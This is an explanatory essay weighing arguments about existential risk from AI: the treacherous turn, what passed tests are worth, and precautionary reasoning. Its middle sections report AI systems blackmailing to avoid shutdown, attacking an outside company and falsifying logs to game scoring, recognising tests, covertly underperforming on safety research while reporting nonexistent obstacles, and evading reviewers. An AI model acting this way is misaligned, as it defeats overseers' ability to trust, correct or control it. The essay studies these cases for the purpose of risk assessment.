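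Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to shuffle his values, most of which would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Similarly, many possible goals would be disastrous in a superintelligent machine, but it is unclear how many of them training could easily produce.

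The usual reply is that training may still produce goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes two ways this has happened in simple systems. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. They rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases, an agent learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

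Thorstad doubts that mistakes like these would grow into catastrophes. Modern language models understand instructions and morality far better than the tomato agent did, and their training covers a much wider range of situations. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as an AI does in an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He adds that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to what Bostrom's argument requires.

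The GPT-4o test does not show whether a model that knows the right answer would act on it. In his earlier paper, Thorstad accepts that someone could argue that superintelligent machines would lack moral motivation, but says anyone who holds this view has to argue for it rather than assume it.

Cappelen and colleagues offer some evidence that unintended behaviour occurs in complex systems as well as simple ones. They cite a report by Anthropic that one version of Claude, in tests, tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour. However, Claude might have been imitating stories about machines, and blackmailing one supervisor is far less extreme than seeking power over humanity.

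Goals that training produces by mistake would probably resemble the intended goal. An agent trained to open chests, for example, might learn to collect keys instead. This resemblance could make mistaken goals safer than random ones, because a system that had almost learned what its makers wanted might still care about people. It could also make them more dangerous, because keys are a resource, and an agent that valued resources for their own sake would gather them even when it had no further use for them.

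Someone who accepts all this can still use Bostrom's argument. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that training will give a very capable machine goals that make it safe. If it does not, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine will seek dangerous amounts of power. She therefore puts the chance of dangerous power-seeking at 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Bostrom's argument can help her choose the 50% figure, but only evidence about training can support the 90%.

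### What a worried man and his unworried sister can say

Suppose a man fears superintelligent machines and his sister does not. He can use the example of the two doors to argue that not knowing a machine's goals doesn't justify expecting it to be indifferent between keeping options and losing them. She can answer that the machine won't prefer the door with more options if that door is dangerous enough to it or offers nothing it cares about.

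She can cite Gallow's results to argue that, even if a machine's desires were random, catastrophe would not follow without further assumptions about its situation. But she can't say he has shown such a machine to be harmless. Her brother can fairly say that a machine might resist changes to its goals, which would make early training mistakes harder to correct.

Tarsney gives the brother a stronger reply, that a machine with a good chance of near-absolute power would find that power tempting whether its goals were easy or hard to satisfy. The brother would still need evidence that a machine will have such a chance and won't already be satisfied with what it has. If his sister expects a world of many rival systems, she can say that Tarsney's results support relatively few predictions about them. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to give machines the right goals, but he says that even a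 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

Given Thorstad's objections, the sister can reasonably ask why a machine trained by people would want so much power that it would ruin humanity to get it. Her brother can cite the tomatoes, the keys and the blackmail as signs that training can go wrong, but none of them shows a machine that wanted nearly that much power. Gallow thinks that nobody can settle such questions by reasoning alone, and recommends studying what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

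## Whether good behaviour can show that a system is safe

The brother and sister could try to settle their argument by testing a machine. She might say that if it behaves well in thousands of realistic trials, its training has probably worked. He could answer that good behaviour proves little, because a capable machine with bad aims would also behave well while people were watching, to avoid being retrained or switched off.

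Even a simple machine can behave well only while it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an official emissions test and reduce emissions until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Engineers had written that software to deceive regulators, but people fear that an AI system might do something similar without anyone having programmed it to.

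Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn". An unfriendly machine would cooperate until it was strong enough that human opposition no longer mattered, and only then reveal its goals. It might also hide how capable it was and "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests."

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) noticed that Bostrom's argument resembles one in a much older debate about God and suffering. Many philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that the deer's suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and so God probably doesn't exist.

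Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is pointless". They say that humans know only some of the goods and evils there are and have no reason to think that the ones they know are typical, so God may have a reason for the deer's suffering that nobody could think of.

Bostrom's critics also reason from appearances. They propose keeping a new AI in a closed, simulated environment and testing it repeatedly. If it seems benevolent there, they argue, it probably is, and people can release it. Bostrom replies that the machine may have plans that humans can't detect. In both debates, one side defends a belief about a very powerful mind by saying that people understand too little to judge it by what they see.

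Accepting this defence can have troubling consequences. Almost anyone who found a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding and close to death, would help at once. But critics say that sceptical theists should hesitate, because for all they know the child's suffering serves some greater good. Sceptical theists have replies, and Danaher doesn't judge who is right. He asks whether accepting the treacherous turn has similar consequences, though only for beliefs about AI.

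Danaher thinks that if a machine could hide its intelligence, one might be doing so already. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz show. He concludes that either the idea of the treacherous turn is absurd or people should be far more cautious than even Bostrom asks, but he doesn't choose between the two.

### Is the suspicion absurd?

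The argument for absurdity has two premises: an idea that commits people to absurd beliefs should be abandoned or revised, and the treacherous turn is such an idea. Danaher supports the second premise by pointing out that engineers constantly infer how a machine will behave from how it has behaved, and that this has worked well. He also compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but nobody acts on that doubt.

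The comparison with Hume is weaker than it looks. Hume's doubt applies equally to everything and gives no particular reason to expect a change tomorrow, whereas the doubt about AI rests on the specific possibility that the machine might be able to detect when testing has stopped. A shopkeeper who is sure the sun will rise can still reasonably wonder how a cashier who has only ever worked on camera will behave off it. The engineers' good record also comes mostly from machines that could not distinguish a test from ordinary use. The Volkswagens could, and their emissions in tests did not predict their emissions on the road.

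Someone can also believe that deception is possible without suspecting Watson. In 2015 a reasonable person might have put the chance that Watson was secretly plotting at one in a billion, because IBM's engineers knew roughly how it found its answers. She could then ignore the possibility even if no test could rule it out. Danaher complains of "an absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people in this debate treat a scenario as important merely because it is possible. That is a fair objection to anyone who does so. But he also says that a 5% or 10% risk may be enough to take seriously when the stakes are this high, so the dispute is about how probable deception is.

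### Does it call for far more caution?

The opposite argument starts from how little people know about how a superintelligent machine would reason. If this means they can't dismiss strange scenarios, they can't be reassured by the machine's good behaviour or its benefits, because it could be useful for years while working towards something terrible. Danaher says that people who accept this should be shutting down all AI research and hoping that no existing system has already turned against them.

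He adds that doubts about AI may be better founded than doubts about God. If God made everything, everything people see is some evidence of what God intends, but people see only a little of an AI in a closed test. This is true of the AI's behaviour, but people have other evidence about AI that they don't have about God, because they build AI systems, choose what to reward in training and can examine the internals of the trained systems.

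The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. If good behaviour isn't evidence either way, the probability of danger is the same after a test as before it. Someone who started at one in a billion still has no reason to stop AI research, but someone who started at 10% and was relying on tests to lower it has a reason to be more cautious. How much more depends on how many dangerous systems could pass the tests.

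### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 10% of AI systems of a certain kind are dangerous, and that safe systems pass a test 99% of the time. Dangerous systems pass 20% of the time if they cannot deceive the testers and 99% of the time if they can. Out of 10,000 systems, 1,000 are dangerous and 9,000 are safe.

| Dangerous systems able to deceive | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is dangerous |
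|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 8,910 | about 2.2% |
| Half | 595 | 8,910 | about 6.3% |
| All | 990 | 8,910 | 10% |

Tests therefore lose their value gradually. Both of Danaher's conclusions concern the bottom row, where passing is no evidence of safety. In the middle row, a pass still reduces the danger by more than a third.

Repeating the test helps much less when some systems can deceive. If none can, passing a second, independent test lowers the probability that a system is dangerous from 2.2% to under 0.5%. If half can, the probability falls only from 6.3% to about 5.5%, and further passes can't lower it below about 5.3%, because the deceivers pass as often as the safe systems do.

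Failing a test can be strong evidence that a system is dangerous, even when passing is only weak evidence that it is safe. If half the dangerous systems can deceive, 405 dangerous systems and 90 safe ones will fail, so a system that fails has an 82% chance of being dangerous.

Nobody knows the actual numbers, and "dangerous" can describe anything from a careless coding assistant to a machine that would harm humanity. But researchers can study whether AI systems recognise when they are being tested and whether they try to mislead the people who run them.

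### The July 2026 attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

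Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by accident. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had succeeded. About 7% of the records that the investigators assessed contained falsification, all of it small in scale.

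This bears on the deception problem, since the agents tried to mislead whoever or whatever was judging them. It also supports the claim that training can produce aims nobody intended. But the agents were trying to get a good score, and the investigators report no attempt to gain lasting power over people. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals.

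Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that a British evaluation had found agents based on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

### Systems that recognise a test

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's finding that, in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100.

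Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its aims in either direction, although they look like a huge improvement. Models like Astra write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and at the highest effort setting Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

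A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. OpenAI tried to separate the two by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Neither was flagged for misbehaving as part of a wider plan against people's wishes. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than a low score alone, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

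A system's awareness that it is being tested can also make a bad result less alarming. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the targets might not be real. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they weren't, the result would show less about what it would do to real companies. But the institute notes that other developers' models had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before causing real incidents.

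The biggest change came in a test that OpenAI built after the July attack. Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, found this discouraging and compared it to "whack-a-mole", according to the newsletter Transformer. He suspects that OpenAI suppressed particular kinds of misbehaviour without removing whatever caused them. OpenAI answers that it built no training exercises to match this test, though it did penalise cheating in general.

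Testing a system in new situations can help to show who is right, because a patch for one behaviour shouldn't carry over well to others. OpenAI built two other tests after Astra's training had ended. In one, Astra never tried to get round a refusal from an automatic reviewer, while Sol did so 5% of the time. In the other, Astra looked for a way round a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The improvement carried over to both tests but was incomplete.

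### A problem that the tests missed

Before the release, the AI Security Institute had also checked whether Astra would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no cases. OpenAI's researchers then began to notice that Astra was doing such work badly. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors raised no alarm.

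OpenAI then tested the models on matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others. Sol scored almost the same on both.

One explanation is that Astra was working against AI safety. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, prefers a simpler one. Safety research often involves activities that look harmful, such as trying to make a model misbehave, and Astra may have become reluctant to help with them, though it didn't openly refuse. This fits with the gap growing by half when OpenAI told Astra to be careful, and shrinking substantially once OpenAI excluded every case in which Astra's reasoning expressed even slight ethical doubt.

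An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, says that Astra makes subtle mistakes in the institute's videos but not in those he produces for a youth arts charity. Unease about apparent harm explains this less well, because making a video isn't a dangerous experiment. But this is one person's impression, and he also says that he dislikes OpenAI. A better check would compare safety tasks that look harmful with safety tasks that don't. If Astra is merely uneasy about apparent harm, it should do worse only on the tasks that look harmful.

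Either way, a model covertly did worse work than it could have, and a careful test beforehand had not revealed this. This supports the claim that good test results can mislead, but only weakly supports the claim that the model had a hostile plan. The episode also shows that concealment can fail, because people noticed the problem during ordinary work.

### Shelved models and reassuring scores

Testing has sometimes exposed problems before a model was released. In late September OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks.

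This is evidence for Hanson's view that companies test their products closely, and for the view that they can catch mistakes one at a time. It is also evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically bring better behaviour. But a model that fails openly is easy to catch, so we can infer little from the decision about whether OpenAI would have caught a model that hid the same faults.

Later figures look better. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI models behave. One of its measures is reward hacking, which Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes as seeking a high score instead of fulfilling the task's real purpose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

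Such a wide spread suggests that making AI capable doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour. The measurements are also independent, which matters because most public data on safety comes from the companies that sell the models. But they cover only 25 scenarios, and a model that detected they were tests could score just as well.

Developers' overall judgements are mixed. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 as low, and METR agreed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A developer can consistently hold that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that much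 more capable ones might. A low risk rating for today's models, even if right, is therefore weak evidence about the main fear.

### Evidence other than behaviour

Investigators could check the Volkswagens' test results by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads and by reading the software. AI researchers can copy the first method by studying ordinary use, as OpenAI did when its staff complained about Astra. The second is harder, because nobody writes the rules that a modern AI system follows, and researchers can interpret only parts of what training produces.

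Even partial evidence of this kind could be valuable. In the bottom row of the table, every dangerous system can deceive the testers, so a pass leaves the chance of danger at 10%. Suppose researchers could inspect a system's internal workings in a way that it could not influence, and that this inspection cleared 95% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones. A system that it cleared would have a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. An inspection that misses nearly a third of dangerous systems can therefore be more informative than any number of behavioural tests that every dangerous system can pass.

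A system's written reasoning partly shows how it reaches a decision, and the investigators of the July attack relied on it. But this evidence can also gradually become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain signs of misbehaviour, and that Astra could more easily control what it wrote there. Astra could also sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to try. OpenAI says its most worrying results come from such tests, and it found no sign that Astra was hiding complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI is now looking at methods that monitor a model's internal activity instead.

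Training records are another source of evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour seen in an incident, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. If investigators found that training had rewarded agents for getting a high score by any means, and the cheating stopped everywhere once developers removed that reward, there would be much less reason to share Greenblatt's worry about patches.

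### Whether the fear could be proved wrong

Some critics say the fear is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. In their view, people who hold the fear treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that it is dangerous and its good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding something.

Nobody can consistently reason that way. In the example where half of the dangerous systems can deceive, a system has a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing. The probability that it is dangerous falls to 6.3% if it passes and rises to 82% if it fails. As in Garfinkel's example of studying climate change, these probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must average out to the starting figure. Anyone who would become more afraid after a failure must therefore become at least slightly less afraid after a pass. Good behaviour could be a sign of danger only if dangerous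 systems passed more often than safe ones, and in that case a failure would be reassuring.

The critics have a point about the prediction that AI will eventually cause human extinction. The prediction has no deadline, so a year without a catastrophe can't refute it. But it depends on narrower claims, which people can check much sooner.

| Question | Should lower the fear | Should raise the fear |
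|---|---|---|
| Do systems behave the same when they don't suspect a test? | Ordinary use matches the test results | Serious misbehaviour appears only outside tests |
| Does training remove the causes of misbehaviour? | Improvements carry over to new situations | Old faults return in new forms |
| Do more capable systems become harder to check? | Inspection reliably finds bad aims that researchers planted | Systems conceal more as they improve |
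| Do systems seek power beyond their tasks? | Agents with wide access give it up when told to | Agents secretly pursue long-term plans of their own |

People who fear AI predicted some of these observations. Bostrom wrote in 2014 about machines that would deliberately do badly on tests. Zvi says that the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had worried for some time that AI might sabotage safety research, and that checking for it had seemed rather silly and paranoid. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the world, included the same danger. It also predicted that models would rely less on written reasoning, which Transformer says happened months earlier than the scenario predicted. These predictions deserve some credit, though the one about sabotage would be less impressive if the innocent explanation of Astra's poor work is correct. The same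 people have said less about what would reassure them.

Those who are less afraid also made commitments. Bostrom's critics said that repeated good behaviour in realistic trials should count as evidence of safety, and Pinker expected engineers not to give power to a single-minded machine. OpenAI had a category for the worst behaviour, in which an action forms part of a broader plan, and says no real case has ever fallen into it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to hold back more powerful models if OpenAI's ability to monitor them fell below a certain level. But as Transformer points out, that level is unclear, so outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed it.

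The events of 2026 should change some parts of a person's view much more than others. Someone might have thought there was a 20% chance that training would leave a very capable AI willing to deceive its makers in pursuit of its own aims, and a 5% chance that such an AI would then cause human extinction, which gives an overall estimate of 1%. If the year's incidents raised the first figure to 60% and left the second unchanged, the overall estimate should rise to 3%, a large change that still leaves extinction unlikely.

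None of the incidents gives her much reason to change the 5%. That figure depends on whether an AI would pursue a goal that required removing humanity, and whether it could succeed against people who were trying to stop it. The July agents were pursuing a score, and their attack wound down as their runs ended. She should allow for an unknown number of undiscovered deceptions, but she can't infer from that whether any of them would be fatal.

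## How to act on a fear that is not established

A couple can keep a fire extinguisher in the kitchen without expecting their house to burn down. A fire is possible and would be terrible, and an extinguisher is cheap. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 3% can expect it never to happen and still have good reason to guard against it.

The probability of a danger depends on the evidence. Whether to take a precaution also depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of it the precaution would prevent, and what drawbacks the precaution has. Some people confuse these questions and argue that extinction must be fairly likely because it would be so terrible. Others argue that nobody needs to do anything because it is unlikely. The impala in Nesse's smoke detector principle avoids both mistakes when it runs from a noise that is almost certainly not a lion.

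The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says it is often unclear whether confident critics of the fear think the chance of disaster is negligible, or accept that it isn't but think people should ignore it anyway.

### Jonas and the use of imagined harm

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people should consult their fears before the evidence is complete. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) is mostly about the environment and the manipulation of human life, where he thought technology could now do worldwide and irreversible damage.

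Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear", where a heuristic is an aid to discovery. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes his starting point: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Suppose a woman imagines a future in which machines make every important decision and everyone is healthy, rich and entertained. If the picture disturbs her, she has learned that she wants people to govern themselves as well as to be comfortable, but she has learned nothing about how likely that future is.

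Nobody has experienced the harms Jonas had in mind, so people have to imagine them. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* distinguishes the fear he wanted from the kind that overcomes us when we face something frightening. People have to cultivate the first kind deliberately, by letting the fate of future generations move them.

Jonas also wanted people to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. He held that humanity's survival comes before any improvement in how people live, because responsibility can exist only while there are people to bear it. People who act on a gloomy forecast that turns out to be wrong give up some progress, but if they act on a mistaken hopeful one, they may lose everything. Still, he did not want gloomy forecasts to overrule every other consideration. He called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search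 for what is good, but not the last word, and he warned against letting it paralyse people.

Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes Jonas as saying that people make prophecies of doom to prevent them from coming true, so it would be very unjust to mock the "alarmists" when the doom doesn't come. He is right when the warning led people to prevent the harm, as fear of famine partly did. But anyone who raises a false alarm can claim the same credit, so it is worth checking whether anyone did something that could have prevented the harm.

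Jonas's rule is harder to follow when both sides forecast terrible outcomes. Cowen fears what might happen to a country that holds back on AI, and others fear what might happen if it doesn't. The rule gives people a reason to consider the worst possibilities early, but no way to choose between two of them.

### Weak and strong precaution

According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, though he never used the term. Versions of the principle demand very different things.

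The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A minister who accepts this cannot delay a measure only because nobody has proved the danger, but she can still decide that it costs too much.

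The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until the people who want to pursue it have shown that it is safe. An AI company would then have to prove that its next model could not cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to do.

*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes Weckert and Moor's version, which falls between these. They give avoiding harm more weight than gaining benefits, because most people think it is worse to drown a child than to fail to save one who is drowning. On their view, a company should worry more about releasing a model that might kill a thousand people than about withholding one that might save a thousand. This works only if there is a real moral difference between harming and failing to help. It is also unclear whether a government that bans something that would have saved lives is harming people or failing to help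 them.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether international law obliges states to regulate AI on this basis. It finds fairly strong support for precaution as a legal principle but no settled meaning for the term, so a state could endorse the principle and do very little.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. If a government bans nuclear power because a reactor might melt down, power companies may burn more coal, and the smoke will kill people, so the principle forbids the ban too. Similarly, a ban on AI might deprive patients of new treatments, and nobody can prove that it wouldn't. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

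Defenders usually reply by restricting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself accepts versions of this kind. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and could not accept a realistic outcome of the alternatives.

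People who fear AI can fairly say that they lack reliable probabilities and that extinction is unacceptable. The condition about gains is more doubtful, because a man with an incurable disease may not be content with a world without superhuman machines, even if a healthy woman of thirty may be. Much of the disagreement is about whether extinction is a realistic outcome, so Gardiner's rule can't settle it.

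Irreversibility is a better argument for caution, because a country that pauses AI can start again, but nobody can undo extinction. Delay also causes losses that nobody can undo, since patients may die waiting for a cure that AI would have led to. Extinction would be a far larger loss, so the argument still favours caution, but only if the chance of extinction is not too small.

### Chappell's minimal argument

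Chappell offers an argument that tries to show only that AI safety deserves urgent attention:

1. People will build superintelligent AI sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and we shouldn't assume that politics or society will.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five.
3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even without sudden leaps in ability, people might gradually lose control.
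4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or lost control. A 1% chance, within a decade, of building something we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.
5. So the risk from AI calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

Most of the objections he received concern the second premise. An AI researcher answered that the chance in any given decade is far below 1%, and that language models are little evidence of a higher chance because they can't identify the abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. The researcher compared the present excitement to 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do. Engineers finished the first general-purpose electronic computer about a century later, in 1945.

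Chappell replied that Lovelace could have been about 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have allowed the 1% he asks for. He also thought it was not credible to deny that our own time would make a list of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence. Another participant roughly calculated that a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, spread evenly, gives 2.5% per decade, and that cutting this to a fifth for the next decade leaves 0.5%. He thought even that was worth worrying about.

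Another critic complained that nobody can test such a claim. If ten years pass without superintelligence, people who gave it a 0.002%, 2% or even 60% chance can all say they were reasonable. He added that many intelligent people have believed in extrasensory perception, yet nobody concludes that it has a 1% chance of being real. But extrasensory perception would probably break known laws of physics, whereas superintelligence would not, and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

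The third premise doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. "We can't be confident of surviving" could describe a 10% chance or a 50% chance. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving, the overall risk is 0.1% or 0.5%. So someone can accept every premise and still think disaster is unlikely, and which precautions she should support depends on how unlikely she thinks it is.

The AI researcher also rejected the fourth premise. He said that companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. If others are already working on a problem, a donor may have good reason to give elsewhere, but this is a weak reason for society to stop the work. His second objection is more serious. The events of 2026 weaken it, because researchers can now observe AI agents that try to mislead their testers, though nobody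 knows how much this reveals about far more capable systems.

### When a chance is too small to matter

One of Chappell's readers put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. He supported some precautions but saw nothing urgent. When the probability is that small, a sceptic may suspect that the argument for acting rests only on the size of the stakes.

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. In Bostrom's later version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet for an enormous reward the next day. Suppose the wallet holds £10 and Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will pay. If the mugger promises something worth £1,000 trillion, the expected reward is £1,000, so Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet, and the mugger can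 promise more if he hesitates.

The same can happen with AI if people count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent trillions of trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs almost everything else a government does.

The mugger has no evidence, and he can raise the promised reward faster than Pascal can lower his credence. Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing, so the two possibilities may cancel out, as they did for the dropped pencil. Comparing the fear of AI to the mugging is fair unless there is some evidence that the danger is real and that a particular precaution would reduce it.

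Ordinary behaviour gives some idea of the credence at which the comparison stops applying, though no calculation fixes it. Most people would refuse to board a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing, and nobody would call them victims of a mugging for refusing. People insure their homes against fire, though the chance of one in a given year is roughly 1 in 1,000. American aviation regulators aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion per flight hour. But airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so even tiny risks add up, and engineers have long records to work from. For a single event with no such record, a credence of one in a billion may mean only that someone couldn't rule the event out.

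So the comparison fails at a probability of 1% and is weak at 0.1%. It becomes a reasonable worry at around one in a million, especially if it would be hard to show why the estimate shouldn't be one in a billion instead.

A person can also check whether her conclusion depends on counting future generations. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in ten million chance of extinction over ten years amounts to 800 expected deaths, or 80 a year. That would justify about as much effort as any other hazard that kills 80 people a year. A 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which she can consider serious without counting anyone unborn.

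One person's contribution may still have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. The same is true of a single vote, yet people don't usually conclude that elections are unimportant.

### A study, a precaution and a halt

Suppose an AI disaster would do £1,000 billion of damage to a country. This is much less than the harm of extinction, which would outweigh everything else in the calculation. The government can fund a £20 million study to find faults that engineers could fix, which would avert 5% of the expected harm. It can require inspections and better security at every large AI company for £2 billion, which would avert 30%. Or it can halt the most advanced work for several years, which would cost £40 billion, mostly in lost benefits. The halt would avert only 60% of the expected harm because other countries might carry on.

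The net benefit of each option is:

credence × £1,000 billion × share of harm averted − cost

| Option | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | +£0.03 billion | +£0.48 billion | +£4.98 billion |
| Inspections and security | −£1.7 billion | +£1 billion | +£28 billion |
| Halt | −£39.4 billion | −£34 billion | +£20 billion |

The study is worth funding at all three credences, so people whose estimates differ a hundredfold can support it. Inspections are worthwhile only at credences above about 0.67%, so the person at 0.1% should oppose them and the other two should support them.

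The government should not order a halt just because a halt is better than doing nothing, since inspections may be better still. A halt is better than doing nothing once the credence is above about 6.7%. Compared with inspections, it averts another 30% of the harm and costs another £38 billion, which is worth paying only if the credence is above about 12.7%. At 10%, therefore, inspections are better than a halt.

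The shares of harm averted are also guesses, and they can matter as much as the credence. If inspections averted only 10% of the harm, their net benefit at a credence of 10% would fall to £8 billion, and the halt would be the best option. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt because only one of them expects inspections to work.

Making the disaster ten times as large would have the same effect as making the credence ten times as high. The person at 0.1% should then support inspections, since the net benefit would be the same as in the 1% column.

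### What finding out is worth

The table counts only the faults that the study helps engineers fix, but a study can also help the government choose between the other options. Suppose an official puts the chance of disaster at 1% because she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and a 90% chance that it carries none. If she must choose now between inspections and doing nothing, she should choose inspections, which have a net benefit of £1 billion.

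If she could first find out whether AI is dangerous, she would pay for inspections only if it was, when they would be worth £28 billion. Her expected benefit would be 0.1 × £28 billion, or £2.8 billion. Finding out is therefore worth up to £1.8 billion to her, because nine times out of ten it would save her from spending £2 billion on unneeded inspections.

Her colleague puts the risk at 0.1%, because he thinks there is only a 1% chance that AI carries the 10% risk. At present he would not pay for inspections. But finding out whether it does is worth up to £280 million to him (0.01 × £28 billion), fourteen times the price of the study.

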